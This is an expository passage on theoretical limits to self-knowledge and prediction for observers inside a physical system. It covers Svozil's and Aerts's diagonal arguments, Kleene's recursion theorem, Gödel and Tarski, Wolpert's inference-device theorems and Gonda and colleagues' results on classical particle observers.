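
Svozil himself raises the objection that in classical physics a measurement can disturb its object as little as one likes. His example is a pair of coupled pendulums, with a very heavy one as the object and a very light one as the measuring device. Similarly, if a ball hits a stationary ball a thousand times heavier head-on and bounces off with no energy lost to heat or deformation, the heavy ball moves off at 0.2 per cent of the light ball's original speed.

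If outcomes are exact numbers, even a tiny shift changes every one of them, so δ still has no fixed point. But real instruments show a limited number of digits. On a display with two decimal places, a shift of 0.00001 leaves nearly every reading unchanged. These readings are fixed points, so the contradiction disappears. Svozil argues that quantum mechanics rules out this way of avoiding the contradiction, because any interaction exchanges at least one quantum of action, the smallest amount that can be exchanged.

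Fankhauser and colleagues also question whether classical physics escapes this limit. In their model, measuring an object's position shifts its momentum by an amount that depends on the measuring device's initial momentum. An observer who knew that momentum could correct for the shift. But if the observer uses a second device to measure the first device's momentum, the second disturbs the first by an amount that depends on the second device's own unknown momentum. A third device would have the same problem. They conclude that the usual claims of unlimited classical precision assume that the apparatus's initial momentum is known. This objection depends on what the observer can know about its apparatus, whereas Svozil's argument requires that every outcome change.

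### An observer that checks its own reliability

Sven Aerts's *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (2005) gives a diagonal proof that does not assume a physical disturbance. The proof concerns yes-or-no properties that a system definitely has or lacks. An observer is "perfect" for such a property if its answer is right whatever state the system is in. The proof's extra premise is *inverse completeness*, which means that for every observer state that tests a property, another gives the opposite answer.

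Being perfect for a property is itself a property of the observer. Aerts asks whether an observer that is perfect for one of its own properties can also establish perfectly that it is perfect for that property. By inverse completeness, the observer must have a state that reverses the answer. Suppose it is in that state and concludes "I am not perfect". If this is correct, the observer has judged itself correctly, so by Aerts's definitions it is perfect, which contradicts its conclusion. Aerts concludes that every observer has some property it cannot observe perfectly, and therefore cannot perfectly observe its own state.

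An example with a few cells shows why an observer might fail to check itself. Suppose cell D controls how cell A reads other cells, so that A copies the cell it reads if D is 0 and takes the opposite value if D is 1. To find out whether it is reading correctly, the observer uses A to read D. A copies D if D is 0 and reverses it if D is 1, so A ends up at 0 either way, which indicates normal operation. Likewise, the truth-tellers and liars of logic puzzles all answer yes when asked whether they tell the truth.

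A second observer whose reading does not depend on D could check the switch. Aerts accepts this, but notes that the second observer has the same problem with its own reliability, and that adding a third does not end the regress. He also allows that real observers can measure many properties correctly with high probability. His result applies to an observer that can answer in reverse, which cell A in the original three-cell world cannot do. Breuer's theorem does not require this ability, so it covers simpler observers.

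Aerts also draws a stronger conclusion. Because more knowledge cannot make an undecidable statement decidable, he holds that some measurement outcomes must be uncertain in the world itself, not only for the observer. The example with the switch does not support this, since D always has a definite value that a second observer can read. *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021) objects to a similar inference from Breuer's theorem. Relational quantum mechanics holds that a system's properties exist only relative to other systems, and some of its defenders use the theorem to argue that a system's correlations with itself have no meaning. The paper accepts that the states of an apparatus cannot encode the state of a whole that includes it, but says it is unclear why this limit on knowledge should affect how the system physically behaves.

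### A program that prints its own description

Self-description seems to require an endless series of descriptions within descriptions, but a short instruction can avoid this:

*Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows the instruction prints an exact copy of it. The text in quotation marks describes only half of the line, and the reader produces the other half by using the same text a second time.

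In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that this is possible in every general-purpose programming language. Number all the programs, and write φₙ for the function that program *n* computes. Let *f* be any computable rule that turns the number of one program into the number of another. According to Kleene's *recursion theorem*, there is always a program *n* for which

φ_*f*(*n*) = φₙ.

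The rule may change the text of program *n*, but it leaves what the program computes unchanged.

Svozil uses the theorem to construct a program that prints its own description. For any number *y*, let *f*(*y*) be the program that ignores its input and prints *y*. Another of Kleene's results shows that a computer can calculate *f*. By the recursion theorem, some program *n* computes the same function as program *f*(*n*). Program *f*(*n*) prints *n*, so program *n* also prints *n*, its own number. Anyone can recover the program's complete text from that number.

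The recursion theorem holds even when *f* is chosen, as in the diagonal argument, to change every answer. For example, *f* could turn each program into one that runs the original and adds 1 to the result. A program that runs forever behaves the same after this change, because it never gives a result to add 1 to. Programs that may run forever thus provide the fixed point that Svozil's disturbance lacks.

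Svozil concludes that a deterministic system capable of general-purpose computation can contain a complete theory of itself. Such a theory describes the system's law, which is usually far simpler than its state. For example, in a row of cases where each cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours, the rule specifies eight new values, one for each combination of three binary digits. Eight cells can store these values even if the row has a billion cells, but storing the state of that row takes a billion bits.

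Breuer's theorem therefore does not prevent part of a system from holding the law of the whole. The law is the same in every state, so an observer can hold it without distinguishing one state from another. For the same reason, an observer cannot work out the actual state from the law alone. The printing program's text stays the same throughout its run, while the computer's memory changes at every step, so someone who reads the finished printout knows what the program does but not how far a particular run has got.

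A system that can contain its law may still be unable to find it. Svozil notes that no method can infer the rule from observed behaviour in every case. A machine that has printed 0 a million times may follow a rule that always prints 0, or one that switches to 1 at the next step. Even knowing the rule does not make every prediction possible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) derives limits on prediction from the fact that the predicting device is part of the universe, without relying on Turing's result.

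### Gödel and Tarski

Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 concerns *formal systems*, collections of axioms and rules for which a machine can check every proof. In its usual modern form, it states that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted within the system. Gödel gave every sentence and proof a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence *G* that is true exactly if the system has no proof of *G*. If *G* were provable, the system would prove a falsehood. So if the system proves only truths, *G* is true but unprovable, and its negation is false and therefore also unprovable.

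The logician Alfred Tarski proved a related theorem that the language of arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. If it could, Gödel's construction would yield a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible. This is the diagonal argument with negation as the function δ, since negation leaves neither truth value unchanged.

In a letter that Svozil quotes, Gödel called this limit on defining truth "the true reason for the existence of undecidable propositions". The language of arithmetic can define which of its sentences are provable but not which are true, so the provable sentences cannot be the same as the true ones. If every provable sentence is true, some true sentence must have no proof.

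Both theorems depend on self-description being possible. Arithmetic can represent its own sentences and rules of proof exactly, and *G* refers to itself by much the same method as the program that prints its own text. Gödel's theorem therefore limits self-knowledge but does not forbid it. It shows that a system with a complete description of its own rules still cannot settle every question, and Tarski's theorem shows that such a system cannot define truth for its own language.

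*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* (2019) makes the stronger claim. It argues that physics refers to itself because people are part of the universe they observe, and that this self-reference makes logical conflicts unavoidable and any universal theory incomplete. But self-reference doesn't always cause conflict. "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true. A contradiction arises only when something reverses every possible answer, as negation does in Tarski's proof.

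Incompleteness can also arise when no law of nature is missing. Suppose a cellular automaton can run any computer program, and a short rule fully determines each of its steps. Turing's result implies that no mechanical method can answer every question of the form "will this cell ever become 1?" A physicist in that world could know the complete law and still face unanswerable questions about its long-term consequences.

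Gödel did not think his theorems mattered for physics, least of all for quantum mechanics. The physicist John Wheeler told Svozil that this may have been due to Einstein, whose low opinion of quantum theory Gödel perhaps shared. Others were more hopeful. Popper discussed self-reference in physics in 1950. According to Aerts, a 1977 paper by Maria Luisa Dalla Chiara was the first to connect self-reference with the quantum measurement problem, the question of why measurements have definite outcomes. In *John von Neumann met Kurt Gödel*, Breuer (1999) asks whether self-reference underlies both that problem and incompleteness. He recalls that Gödel first mentioned his theorem in public at a 1930 conference in Königsberg, during the discussion of a talk by von Neumann, who introduced the measurement problem two years later in his book on quantum mechanics.

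Breuer's theorem about states doesn't depend on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The three-cell world contains no arithmetic, and anyone can settle every question about it by checking its eight states. Its theory is therefore complete, but A still cannot distinguish 110 from 111.

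## Limits on any device that predicts or observes its own universe

Breuer's theorem concerns only the present state of a system, so it does not limit how well an observer can predict the future or remember the past. David Wolpert, a physicist then at NASA, found limits that apply to the past, present and future. His *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* proves that no physical computer, however fast, can correctly carry out every task that people can give it. *Physical limits of inference* extends the argument to anything that observes, predicts or remembers. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates the results more simply and adds an account of what it means for a device to know something.

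### Inference devices

Suppose a forecaster says at 11 o'clock whether the sky will be cloudy at noon. Wolpert starts from the set *U* of all possible histories of the universe, each covering all of space and time. The forecaster is part of the universe, so a history *u* settles the weather, the question she considers and the answer she gives. The theory reduces her to two functions on *U*:

- *X*(*u*), the *setup*, is how she starts out in history *u*, including the question she considers and the state of her instruments.
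- *Y*(*u*), the *conclusion*, is her answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Any such pair of functions is an *inference device*. The definition does not involve time, so it covers cameras and memories as well as forecasts.

The device is meant to find out the value of a third function Γ on *U*, such as the weather at noon, which must have at least two possible values. The device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every value γ, it has a setup *x* such that in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*,

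*Y*(*u*) = +1 if Γ(*u*) = γ, and *Y*(*u*) = −1 otherwise.

For each question "is the value γ?", some setup guarantees the right answer. The forecaster must be able to answer both "will it be cloudy?" and "will it be clear?".

It follows that no device can infer its own conclusion. If Γ is *Y* itself, one of the questions is "is your answer no?". A setup that guaranteed the right answer would make *Y*(*u*) equal +1 exactly when *Y*(*u*) is −1. That would require *Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*), which neither +1 nor −1 satisfies.

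The question can also look like an ordinary one about the future. Suppose the universe's law is deterministic and reversible. The states at 11 o'clock in which the forecaster answers yes lead to a particular set of states at noon. Before 11, someone asks her whether the universe at noon will be outside that set. It will be outside if she answers no and inside if she answers yes, so she is wrong either way. According to *Physical limits of inference*, this remains true even if someone programs the correct answer into the device beforehand.

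A Laplace's demon that is part of the universe it predicts therefore cannot answer every question about the future. Wolpert points out that adding a second demon for the questions the first cannot answer, and an overseer to choose between them, does not remove this limit, because the demons and overseer together form a single device, which also has a question it cannot answer.

### A universe of four histories

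The smallest useful example has two setups and two conclusions, in every combination. The last column contains a function *f* that equals *y* when *x* is 1 and −*y* when *x* is 2.

| History | Setup *x* | Conclusion *y* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| b | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| c | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| d | 2 | −1 | +1 |

To find out whether *f* is +1, one sets the device to 1. Only histories a and b are then possible. The device answers yes in a, where *f* is +1, and no in b, where *f* is −1. To find out whether *f* is −1, one sets the device to 2. It answers yes in c, where *f* is −1, and no in d, where *f* is +1. The device answers both questions correctly, so it infers *f*.

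The device does not infer *y*. It answers "is *y* +1?" correctly under either setup, but it answers "is *y* −1?" incorrectly in all four histories.

There are 14 ways to assign +1 or −1 to the four histories so that both values occur. The device infers only two of these functions, *f* and −*f*, but most of its failures occur because it has only two setups, not because of self-reference. If it had a different setup for each history, it would infer all of the functions except *y* and −*y*. Any other function agrees with *y* in at least one history and disagrees with it in at least one other. The setup for the first history gives the right answer to "is it +1?", and the setup for the second gives the right answer to "is it −1?".

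Such a device succeeds trivially, though, because each of its setups leaves only one possible history and so nothing to predict. Weak inference is such a lenient standard that a device can meet it without doing anything we would call forecasting.

### Devices that infer each other

The same table describes two devices that infer each other. Both have the setup *x*, but the first has the conclusion *y* and the second has the conclusion *f*. The first device infers *f*, as before. The second infers *y*, because *f* equals *y* when *x* is 1 and −*y* when *x* is 2.

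This works only because the two setups always match, so no history has the first device set to 1 and the second set to 2. Wolpert calls two devices *distinguishable* if every combination of their setups occurs in some history, and proves that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other. If the first device infers the second, one of its setups guarantees *Y*₁ = *Y*₂. If the second infers the first, one of its setups guarantees *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁. Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history the conclusions would have to be both equal and opposite.

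Suppose someone asks Bob "will Alice say yes?" and asks Alice "will Bob say no?". If both say yes, Bob is right and Alice is wrong. If Alice says yes and Bob says no, the reverse is true. In the other two cases, exactly one of them is also right. Neither question is about the person who answers it, so this theorem covers more than a device's questions about itself. Alice and Bob could both be infallible only if nobody ever asked them these two questions together.

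Three devices can infer one another in a circle even if every pair of them is distinguishable. Suppose each device has a setup "same", which guarantees that its answer equals the next device's, and a setup "opposite", which guarantees that it differs. Going once round the circle must return the original answer, so the number of devices set to "opposite" must be even. Any two devices' setups can then vary freely, but together they determine the third's. *Physical limits of inference* proves that no circle of any size is possible if all the setups can vary freely at once.

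### Strong inference

While weak inference concerns the value of one quantity, *strong inference* concerns everything another device would do, much as a general-purpose computer can run any other computer's programs. Device A strongly infers device B if, for every setup of B and each of the two questions about B's conclusion, A has a setup that forces B into that setup and guarantees that A answers the question correctly.

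No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they are not distinguishable. Suppose they could, and let *a* be any setup of the first device. The second device has a setup *b* that forces the first into *a* and guarantees opposite conclusions. The first has a setup *c* that forces the second into *b* and guarantees equal conclusions. Whenever the first device has setup *c*, the second has setup *b*, so their conclusions would have to be both equal and opposite.

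*Physical limits of inference* summarises this by stating that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device. This limit applies to a *universal device*, which strongly infers every other device on a given list and weakly infers every function on it. The list must leave out the universal device's own conclusion, which it cannot infer. Two universal devices would have to strongly infer each other, which is impossible, so there is at most one, and there may be none. Many devices may still strongly infer some other device, as when one strongly infers a second and the second strongly infers a third.

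Wolpert half-jokingly calls this a "monotheism theorem". It also applies to a single machine over time, because the same computer a minute later counts as a second device that is a copy of the first. A device can strongly infer its copy only if both have infinitely many setups. A universal machine would therefore need infinitely many setups, and it could be universal at only one moment.

A universal device would also provide a natural measure of how difficult a quantity is to infer. Computer scientists measure the complexity of a text by the length of the shortest program that prints it, but this length depends on the programming language. To calculate *inference complexity*, one finds the least restrictive setup that answers each question, takes the negative logarithm of the share of histories that setup leaves possible, and adds the results for all the questions. If the four histories in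 the table have equal weight, each setup leaves half of them, so the complexity of *f* is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. This value depends on the device, but there is at most one universal device, so using it as the standard removes the ambiguity.

### Control

A device *controls* a function if, for each question about the function's value and each answer to that question, the device has a setup that makes the answer true and makes the device give that answer. The four-history device infers *f* but does not control it, because *f* can still be either +1 or −1 when *x* is set to 1.

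Anything a device controls it also infers, so the earlier limits on inference also apply to control. No device can control its own conclusion, and no two distinguishable devices can control each other. These limits are weaker than they sound, because control here includes giving a correct report. A device with a separate setup for each history can force its own answer to be no, but it cannot at the same time correctly answer "is your answer no?", because the correct answer would be yes.

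A device *semi-controls* a function if it can force the function to take any of its values, without having to report the value. Two devices can semi-control each other's setups only if the setups are the same apart from the names of their values. For example, the two devices that share the setup *x* semi-control each other's setups, because setting one device sets the other.

### Inference with probabilities

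So far a device has counted as successful only if it is always right. If the histories have probabilities, we can also ask how likely it is to be right. Wolpert's measure of *accuracy* is the chance of a right answer minus the chance of a wrong one, averaged over all questions, using the setup that makes this difference largest for each question. Perfect inference has accuracy 1, and guessing a quantity with two possible values has accuracy 0.

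Once small errors are acceptable, distinguishable devices can infer each other almost perfectly. The following example uses a pattern from Wolpert's paper, with two possible sets of probabilities:

| First device's setup | Second device's setup | Answers | Correlated setups | Independent setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | same | 94% | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | opposite | 2% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | opposite | 2% | 25% |
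| 2 | 2 | opposite | 2% | 25% |

A device uses setup 1 to find out whether the other device answers yes, and setup 2 to find out whether it answers no. Its answer is right if it matches the other device's answer under setup 1, or differs from it under setup 2. In the correlated case, a device set to 1 is right in 94 cases out of 96, and a device set to 2 is always right. Each device infers the other with an accuracy of about 0.98, even though every combination of setups can occur. Making the three rare combinations rarer can bring both accuracies arbitrarily close to 1.

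In the independent case, a device set to 2 is still always right, but a device set to 1 is right only half the time. Both accuracies fall to 0.5, and their product is 0.25. Wolpert proves that this product cannot exceed 0.25 when each device has two equally likely setups and the setups are statistically independent. The same formula implies that the accuracies add up to at most 1, so if one device infers the other perfectly, the other can do no better than guess.

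Wolpert notes a resemblance to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which also limits a product of two quantities. But the theory of inference devices contains neither distances nor times, so it cannot yet express a counterpart to the principle. The more useful lesson is that the theorem about distinguishable devices rules out a perfect guarantee even if the troublesome combination of setups hardly ever occurs, but makes serious errors unavoidable only if that combination is common.

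### What a device knows

A device can weakly infer the colour of the sky without ever naming it. For each colour, it needs only a setup that leads it to state correctly that the sky is not that colour. Wolpert therefore defines a stricter notion, *physical knowledge*. To know that the sky is blue in a set of histories, a device needs, for each question about the colour, a setup that guarantees the right answer in every history, inside the set or not. Within the set, it must answer yes to "is it blue?" and no for every other colour.

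This differs from the usual definition in the logic of knowledge, where an agent knows whatever is true in every history it considers possible. By that standard, a rock on the moon could know whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature differs between sunlight and shade. The temperature is a record, but the rock cannot answer questions. The usual definition also implies *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Anyone who knows the product of two huge primes would also know the primes, even without a computer to find them.

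Physical knowledge avoids this consequence. Suppose a thermometer shows only whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees. When it shows yes, the temperature must also be above freezing. But it shows no at both five degrees and minus five, so it cannot reliably indicate whether the temperature is above freezing. When it shows yes, it therefore has physical knowledge that the temperature is ten degrees but not that it is above freezing, although a person reading it can easily work that out.

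This notion also differs from everyday usage, because a device may know that two statements are both true without knowing that the first is true. The earlier limits still apply, so for every device there is some function whose value it never knows, and at least one of any two distinguishable devices never knows the other's conclusion.

There are some questions that a device cannot even ask. *Physical limits of inference* considers devices that keep track of which question they are answering. If one device has ten possible questions with two possible answers each, there are 20 combinations of question and answer. A second device needs at least 20 questions to ask about each of these combinations. The first device would then need at least 40 questions to do the same for the second, but it has only ten. Therefore, no two devices with finitely many questions can ask everything about each other's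 questions and answers, and no such device can ask everything about its own.

### How much the theorems exclude

These results need very few assumptions. They hold in a finite, classical universe without chaos, and they would still hold if devices could compute things that no ordinary computer can or send signals faster than light. The proofs only compare functions on *U* and do not depend on how a device reaches its answer, so better technology cannot overcome these limits.

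But each theorem excludes less than popular accounts suggest. Under the theorem about weak inference, every inference device has some quantity it cannot infer, though the quantity may differ between devices. Scientific American instead reported that some quantities are beyond every device in a universe. In any universe with at least three histories, for every function there is a possible device that infers it. For example, a second forecaster may well be able to say whether the first will answer no.

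Wolpert's theorems, like Breuer's, do not prevent a physicist from knowing the law that all the histories in *U* obey. A theory of everything would describe that law, so the theorems do not justify the advice in Live Science's *Why There Can't Be a Theory of Everything* to "call off the search for a theory of everything".

The first theorem also depends on requiring a device to answer both a question and its opposite. Every device correctly answers "is your answer yes?" and fails only on "is your answer no?". If a conclusion of +1 stood for the value +1, every device would infer its own conclusion, just as cell A in the three-cell world is a correct record of itself. *Physical limits of inference* considers such definitions and finds them unsatisfactory, because nothing would fix in advance what a conclusion means. It adds that anyone who really observes something can answer any yes-or-no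 question about it. The requirement is reasonable, but it means the first theorem does not show that a device must be ignorant of its own answer. The forecaster can write "I answered no" a minute later and be right, because her later note is a separate conclusion.

The definition of inference is lenient, so a device that fails it would also fail any stricter one, which strengthens the negative results. The positive results are weaker because a device can meet the definition even if it is right by accident or does not know which question it is answering. Showing that a device infers something therefore does not show that anyone could use it to make forecasts.

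The excluded questions do not matter for most practical purposes. An astronomer's forecast does not affect whether an eclipse occurs, and these theorems do not prevent her from being right every time. The questions matter more when a forecast affects what it predicts. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) proposes a laboratory experiment of this kind. A single photon passes through an interferometer, which splits its path in two and recombines it, and then reaches one of two detectors. The chance that it reaches the first detector is cos²(φ/2), where φ is a phase that a controller can set. The photon always reaches the first detector at φ = 0 and the second at φ = π.

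A computer program must predict, by a fixed deadline, which of an interferometer's two detectors will click. A controller then reads the prediction and sets the interferometer's phase so that the other detector clicks. Before each run, the program receives a complete description of the experiment, including the controller and the program itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that the experiment can contain such a description. Even with this description, no deterministic program that meets the deadline can predict correctly. An ordinary switch could replace the interferometer with the same result.

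This failure requires a physical path from the forecast to the result within the same run. Wani and colleagues call a control system "Gödel-safe" if it blocks that path, for instance by using a forecast only to prepare later runs, but the system can then no longer use the forecast to adjust the current run. If the program's prediction stayed in a sealed envelope until the photon had arrived, the controller could not contradict it, and the prediction could be right. Sealing the envelope would not help with "is your answer no?", because that question is about the answer itself.

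## What observers can learn in a deterministic world of particles

Wolpert's theorems hold whatever the laws of a universe are, so they do not determine how much a particular law restricts an observer. Finding that out requires choosing a law, building an observer from the particles it governs and calculating what the observer's records imply. Rössler wanted such a calculation for his gas but had no method for it. Fankhauser and colleagues carried one out in 2024 for a simpler world of classical particles. In August 2026 the same three researchers, listed as Gonda and colleagues, extended it to 27 cases, which differ in what the observer records, what it knows beforehand and whether it learns about the past, the future or both.

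Many of these observers face an *epistemic horizon*, a limit on what they can learn, set by their physical make-up and the laws of their world. Szangolies (2018), in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, earlier used the term for a limit on any conceivable observer and explored paradoxical self-reference as its possible origin. The particle world contains no paradox, and some of its observers have no horizon.

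### Compatible quantities

Every particle has a position *q* and a momentum *p*. The law is linear, so each new position or momentum is a sum of multiples of the old ones, possibly plus a constant. Particles that move freely or are connected by ideal springs behave this way. The law is also reversible, although the model lets an observer ignore particles it no longer needs.

Whether two quantities are compatible depends on a number called their *Poisson bracket*. For the quantities *aq* + *bp* and *cq* + *dp* of a single particle, the bracket is *ad* − *bc*. For several particles, it is the sum of each particle's contribution. A particle's position and momentum have the bracket 1, and any two positions have the bracket 0. The law preserves brackets, so the bracket of two later quantities stays the same when they are rewritten in terms of the earlier positions and momenta.

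Two quantities are compatible if their bracket is 0. Gonda and colleagues call a set of quantities that are all compatible with each other a *Poisson variable*. All the positions form such a set, and so do all the momenta. A less obvious example is the distance between two particles, *q*₁ − *q*₂, together with their total momentum, *p*₁ + *p*₂. The first particle contributes 1 to the bracket and the second −1, so the total is 0. A world of *n* particles has 2*n* positions and momenta, but a compatible set contains at most *n* independent quantities.

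### What makes up an observer

An observer in this world is a group of particles, some of whose quantities carry its record. Gonda and colleagues consider three kinds of record: an empty one, one consisting of a compatible half of the observer's quantities, and one consisting of the observer's entire state. A dial with a needle is an example of the second kind if the reading includes the needle's position but not its momentum.

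The observer's initial information is a separate matter. To measure an object, the observer needs a measuring system, which I will call a pointer whatever its form.

The observer may know all of the pointer's starting state, none of it, or a compatible half of it (for example, that the needle starts at zero, but not its momentum). In the model, each quantity is either known exactly or completely unknown.

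The observer also knows the law and which interaction took place. It starts with no information about the object, because any such information would have to come from an earlier measurement, which the model would then have to include.

### A measurement with nine possible states

The smallest illustration that Gonda and colleagues use is a particle with three positions and three momenta, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Sums wrap round as on a clock with three hours, so 2 + 1 = 0 and 0 − 1 = 2. The particle has nine possible states. Suppose the pointer is a particle of the same kind, with position *Q* and momentum *P*. The interaction that Fankhauser and colleagues use to measure position then works as follows:

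| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object's position | *q* | *q* |
| Object's momentum | *p* | *p* − *P* |
| Pointer's position | *Q* | *Q* + *q* |
| Pointer's momentum | *P* | *P* |

If the object starts at position 2 with momentum 1, and the pointer starts at position 0 with unknown momentum *P*, the pointer ends at position 2. An observer who records this position can conclude that the object was at 2 and still is. But the object's momentum is now 1, 0 or 2, depending on whether *P* was 0, 1 or 2. If the pointer's starting position were also unknown, the observer would learn nothing about the object from the pointer's final position, because a reading of 2 could come from 0 + 2, 1 + 1 or 2 + 0.

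A better design could not avoid changing the object's momentum. After the interaction, the pointer's position and the object's momentum belong to different particles, so their bracket must be 0. Without the change, these quantities would be *Q* + *q* and *p*, whose bracket is 1. Subtracting *P* from the object's momentum makes the bracket 0.

This measurement is *repeatable*, since a second observer who immediately repeats it also finds position 2. If a further step turns the object's position into its momentum, the pointer's reading of 2 implies that the object's position *was* 2 and that its momentum *is* 2. Gonda and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a measurement of this kind, in which the record gives one quantity about the past and a different one about the future. Such a measurement is not repeatable, because the object's present position is unrelated to the first reading.

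### The 27 cases

In the last three columns of the table, "half" means the observer can learn any compatible set of quantities but nothing more, and "all" means it can learn the object's exact state.

| Known about the pointer beforehand | Recorded | Past | Future | Both, repeatably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, half or all | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nothing | Half | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
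| Nothing | All | All | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Half | All | All | All | Half |
| All | Half | All | All | All |
| All | All | All | All | All |

The first row covers nine cases, and each of the other rows covers three. Each entry describes the best that some suitable observer can do, and that observer may have to be larger than the object. For example, an observer that records only positions needs at least two particles to record both the position and the momentum of one particle.

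### Swapping states

An observer that knows nothing about its pointer can still learn about the past by exchanging the states of pointer and object, much as cell A obtained B's old value when the two exchanged values. If the object has position 2 and momentum 1, the pointer ends up in the state (2, 1) whatever state it started in. An observer whose record is its entire state then knows exactly what state the object was in before the exchange. An observer that records only positions learns only the object's position.

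The swap leaves the pointer's old state in the object, so a second observer who repeats the measurement gets that state, which is unrelated to (2, 1).

### Why prediction needs initial information

No measurement of this kind can tell the observer about the object's future. The object and the pointer have nine possible states each, or 81 together. If the observer knows nothing about either, all 81 are possible at the start. A reversible law never merges two states, so all 81 are still possible at the end. Every pointer state can then occur with every object state, so reading the pointer doesn't rule out any final state of the object.

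If the observer knows that the pointer starts at 0, only 27 joint states are possible at the start and 27 at the end. The pointer and object can therefore end up correlated, for example by always having the same position. Gonda and colleagues point out that the argument applies to any theory with reversible laws, not just their model. Bennett's demon needed blank memory for the same reason.

No process in the model can produce the initial information. Gonda and colleagues leave its origin largely open, but they suggest that the universe may have started in a state of low entropy and that organisms draw on what remains of this order, for instance through sunlight. What an observer learns is conditional on its pointer having started in the assumed state.

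### When the observer records its entire state

The fifth row of the table is the most surprising. An observer that records its entire state and knows half of its pointer's initial state can learn everything about both the past and the future, but a repeatable measurement can give it only half. A measurement with two pointers, based on one from Fankhauser and colleagues, shows how. The first pointer picks up the object's momentum, then the second picks up its position. Both pointers start at position 0, with momenta *P*₁ and *P*₂.

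| System | Before | After | Example before | Example after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pointer | (0, *P*₁) | (*p*, *P*₁) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Object | (*q*, *p*) | (*q* + *P*₁, *p* − *P*₂) | (2, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Second pointer | (0, *P*₂) | (*q* + *P*₁, *P*₂) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

An observer that records only the pointers' positions, and does not know their momenta, reads 1 and 0. It can conclude that the object's momentum was 1 and that the object's position is now 0, but it cannot tell what the object's position was or what its momentum is now.

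Suppose instead that the observer's record includes the pointers' momenta, 1 and 2. The observer can then find the object's original position by subtracting the first pointer's momentum from the second reading, 0 − 1 = 2. It can also calculate the object's present momentum, 1 − 2 = 2, so it knows that the object's state was (2, 1) and is now (0, 2). The disturbance doesn't reduce this knowledge, because the unknown amounts that changed the object also appear in the record. Gonda and colleagues' general method for complete prediction, which Google's AI model Gemini suggested to them, relies on the same effect.

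But the measurement is not repeatable, because a second observer would find that the object's state had been (0, 2), not (2, 1). The first observer cannot put the object back without erasing the reading, because shifting the object's position by −*P*₁ requires an interaction with the first pointer that also subtracts *p* from the pointer's position.

The half-knowledge limit therefore applies only to what this observer can learn while leaving the same facts in place for someone else to find. Gonda and colleagues also prove that such an observer cannot bring the object into an exact state chosen in advance, even though it can find out afterwards exactly which state the object has reached.

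If the observer knows both pointers' momenta beforehand, the difficulty disappears. For example, when both momenta are 0, the pointers' positions become *p* and *q* while the object's state does not change. The observer can learn the object's full state repeatably, although it records only positions.

### Where the half-knowledge limit comes from

The Poisson bracket explains all these results. Suppose an observer wants to learn both *q* and *p* from a record made up of compatible quantities. Two of the recorded quantities must then have the form *q* + *u* and *p* + *v*, where *u* and *v* depend only on the initial state of the pointers. The recorded quantities are compatible, so

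bracket of (*q* + *u*) and (*p* + *v*) = 1 + bracket of *u* and *v* = 0.

The bracket of *u* and *v* must therefore be −1, which makes them incompatible. An observer that knows only a compatible half of the pointers' initial state cannot know both *u* and *v*, and the unknown one spoils part of the record. An observer that knows the whole initial state can subtract both from the record.

This argument fails if the record is the observer's entire state, because the quantities in that state need not be compatible. But the same equation follows if the measurement is repeatable. If the measurement reveals *q* and *p* and leaves both in place, the object's later position is *q* + *u*, and the observer holds a quantity *p* + *v*, with *u* and *v* both known. These two quantities belong to different systems, so their bracket is again 0, and *u* and *v* are again incompatible. Using more of its own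 state as the record does not help the observer, since this version of the argument does not depend on which of its quantities carry the record.

### What the newer paper corrects

In 2024, Fankhauser and colleagues considered only observers that record half of their own state and know half of it beforehand. They proved that such observers can learn only compatible quantities about the object's past. They wrote that an observer with direct access to its complete state could break this limit, which suggested that incomplete self-knowledge caused the limit.

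The 2026 results show that incomplete self-knowledge alone does not produce the limit. An observer that records only half of its state faces no limit if it knows its pointer's complete initial state. Complete self-knowledge removes the limit in the case studied in 2024, but not for repeatable measurements. For those, the limit depends only on the initial information, not on whether the observer records half of its state or all of it. Breuer's theorem still applies to all these observers, but it concerns a system that includes the observer, whereas these limits concern a separate object.

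Gonda and colleagues also withdraw the earlier paper's reason for assuming that the pointer starts at a known position, which was that an observer has access to its own position and can choose to measure only when that position is 0. One problem is that the observer may have to abandon most attempts. With three equally likely positions, one pointer starts at 0 in a third of attempts, but ten pointers all do so in only one attempt in 59,049. A worse problem is that "begin only if the position is 0" is itself a physical process, which the model's law may not allow.

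### Spekkens' toy theory

The physicist Robert Spekkens had earlier built a theory on the half-knowledge limit instead of deriving it. *In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states* (Spekkens, 2008) argues that quantum states describe incomplete knowledge, not reality itself. To support this, Spekkens constructs a simple classical world and restricts what anyone can know about it. According to his *knowledge-balance principle*, someone with maximal knowledge of a system knows exactly as much about its present state as they don't know.

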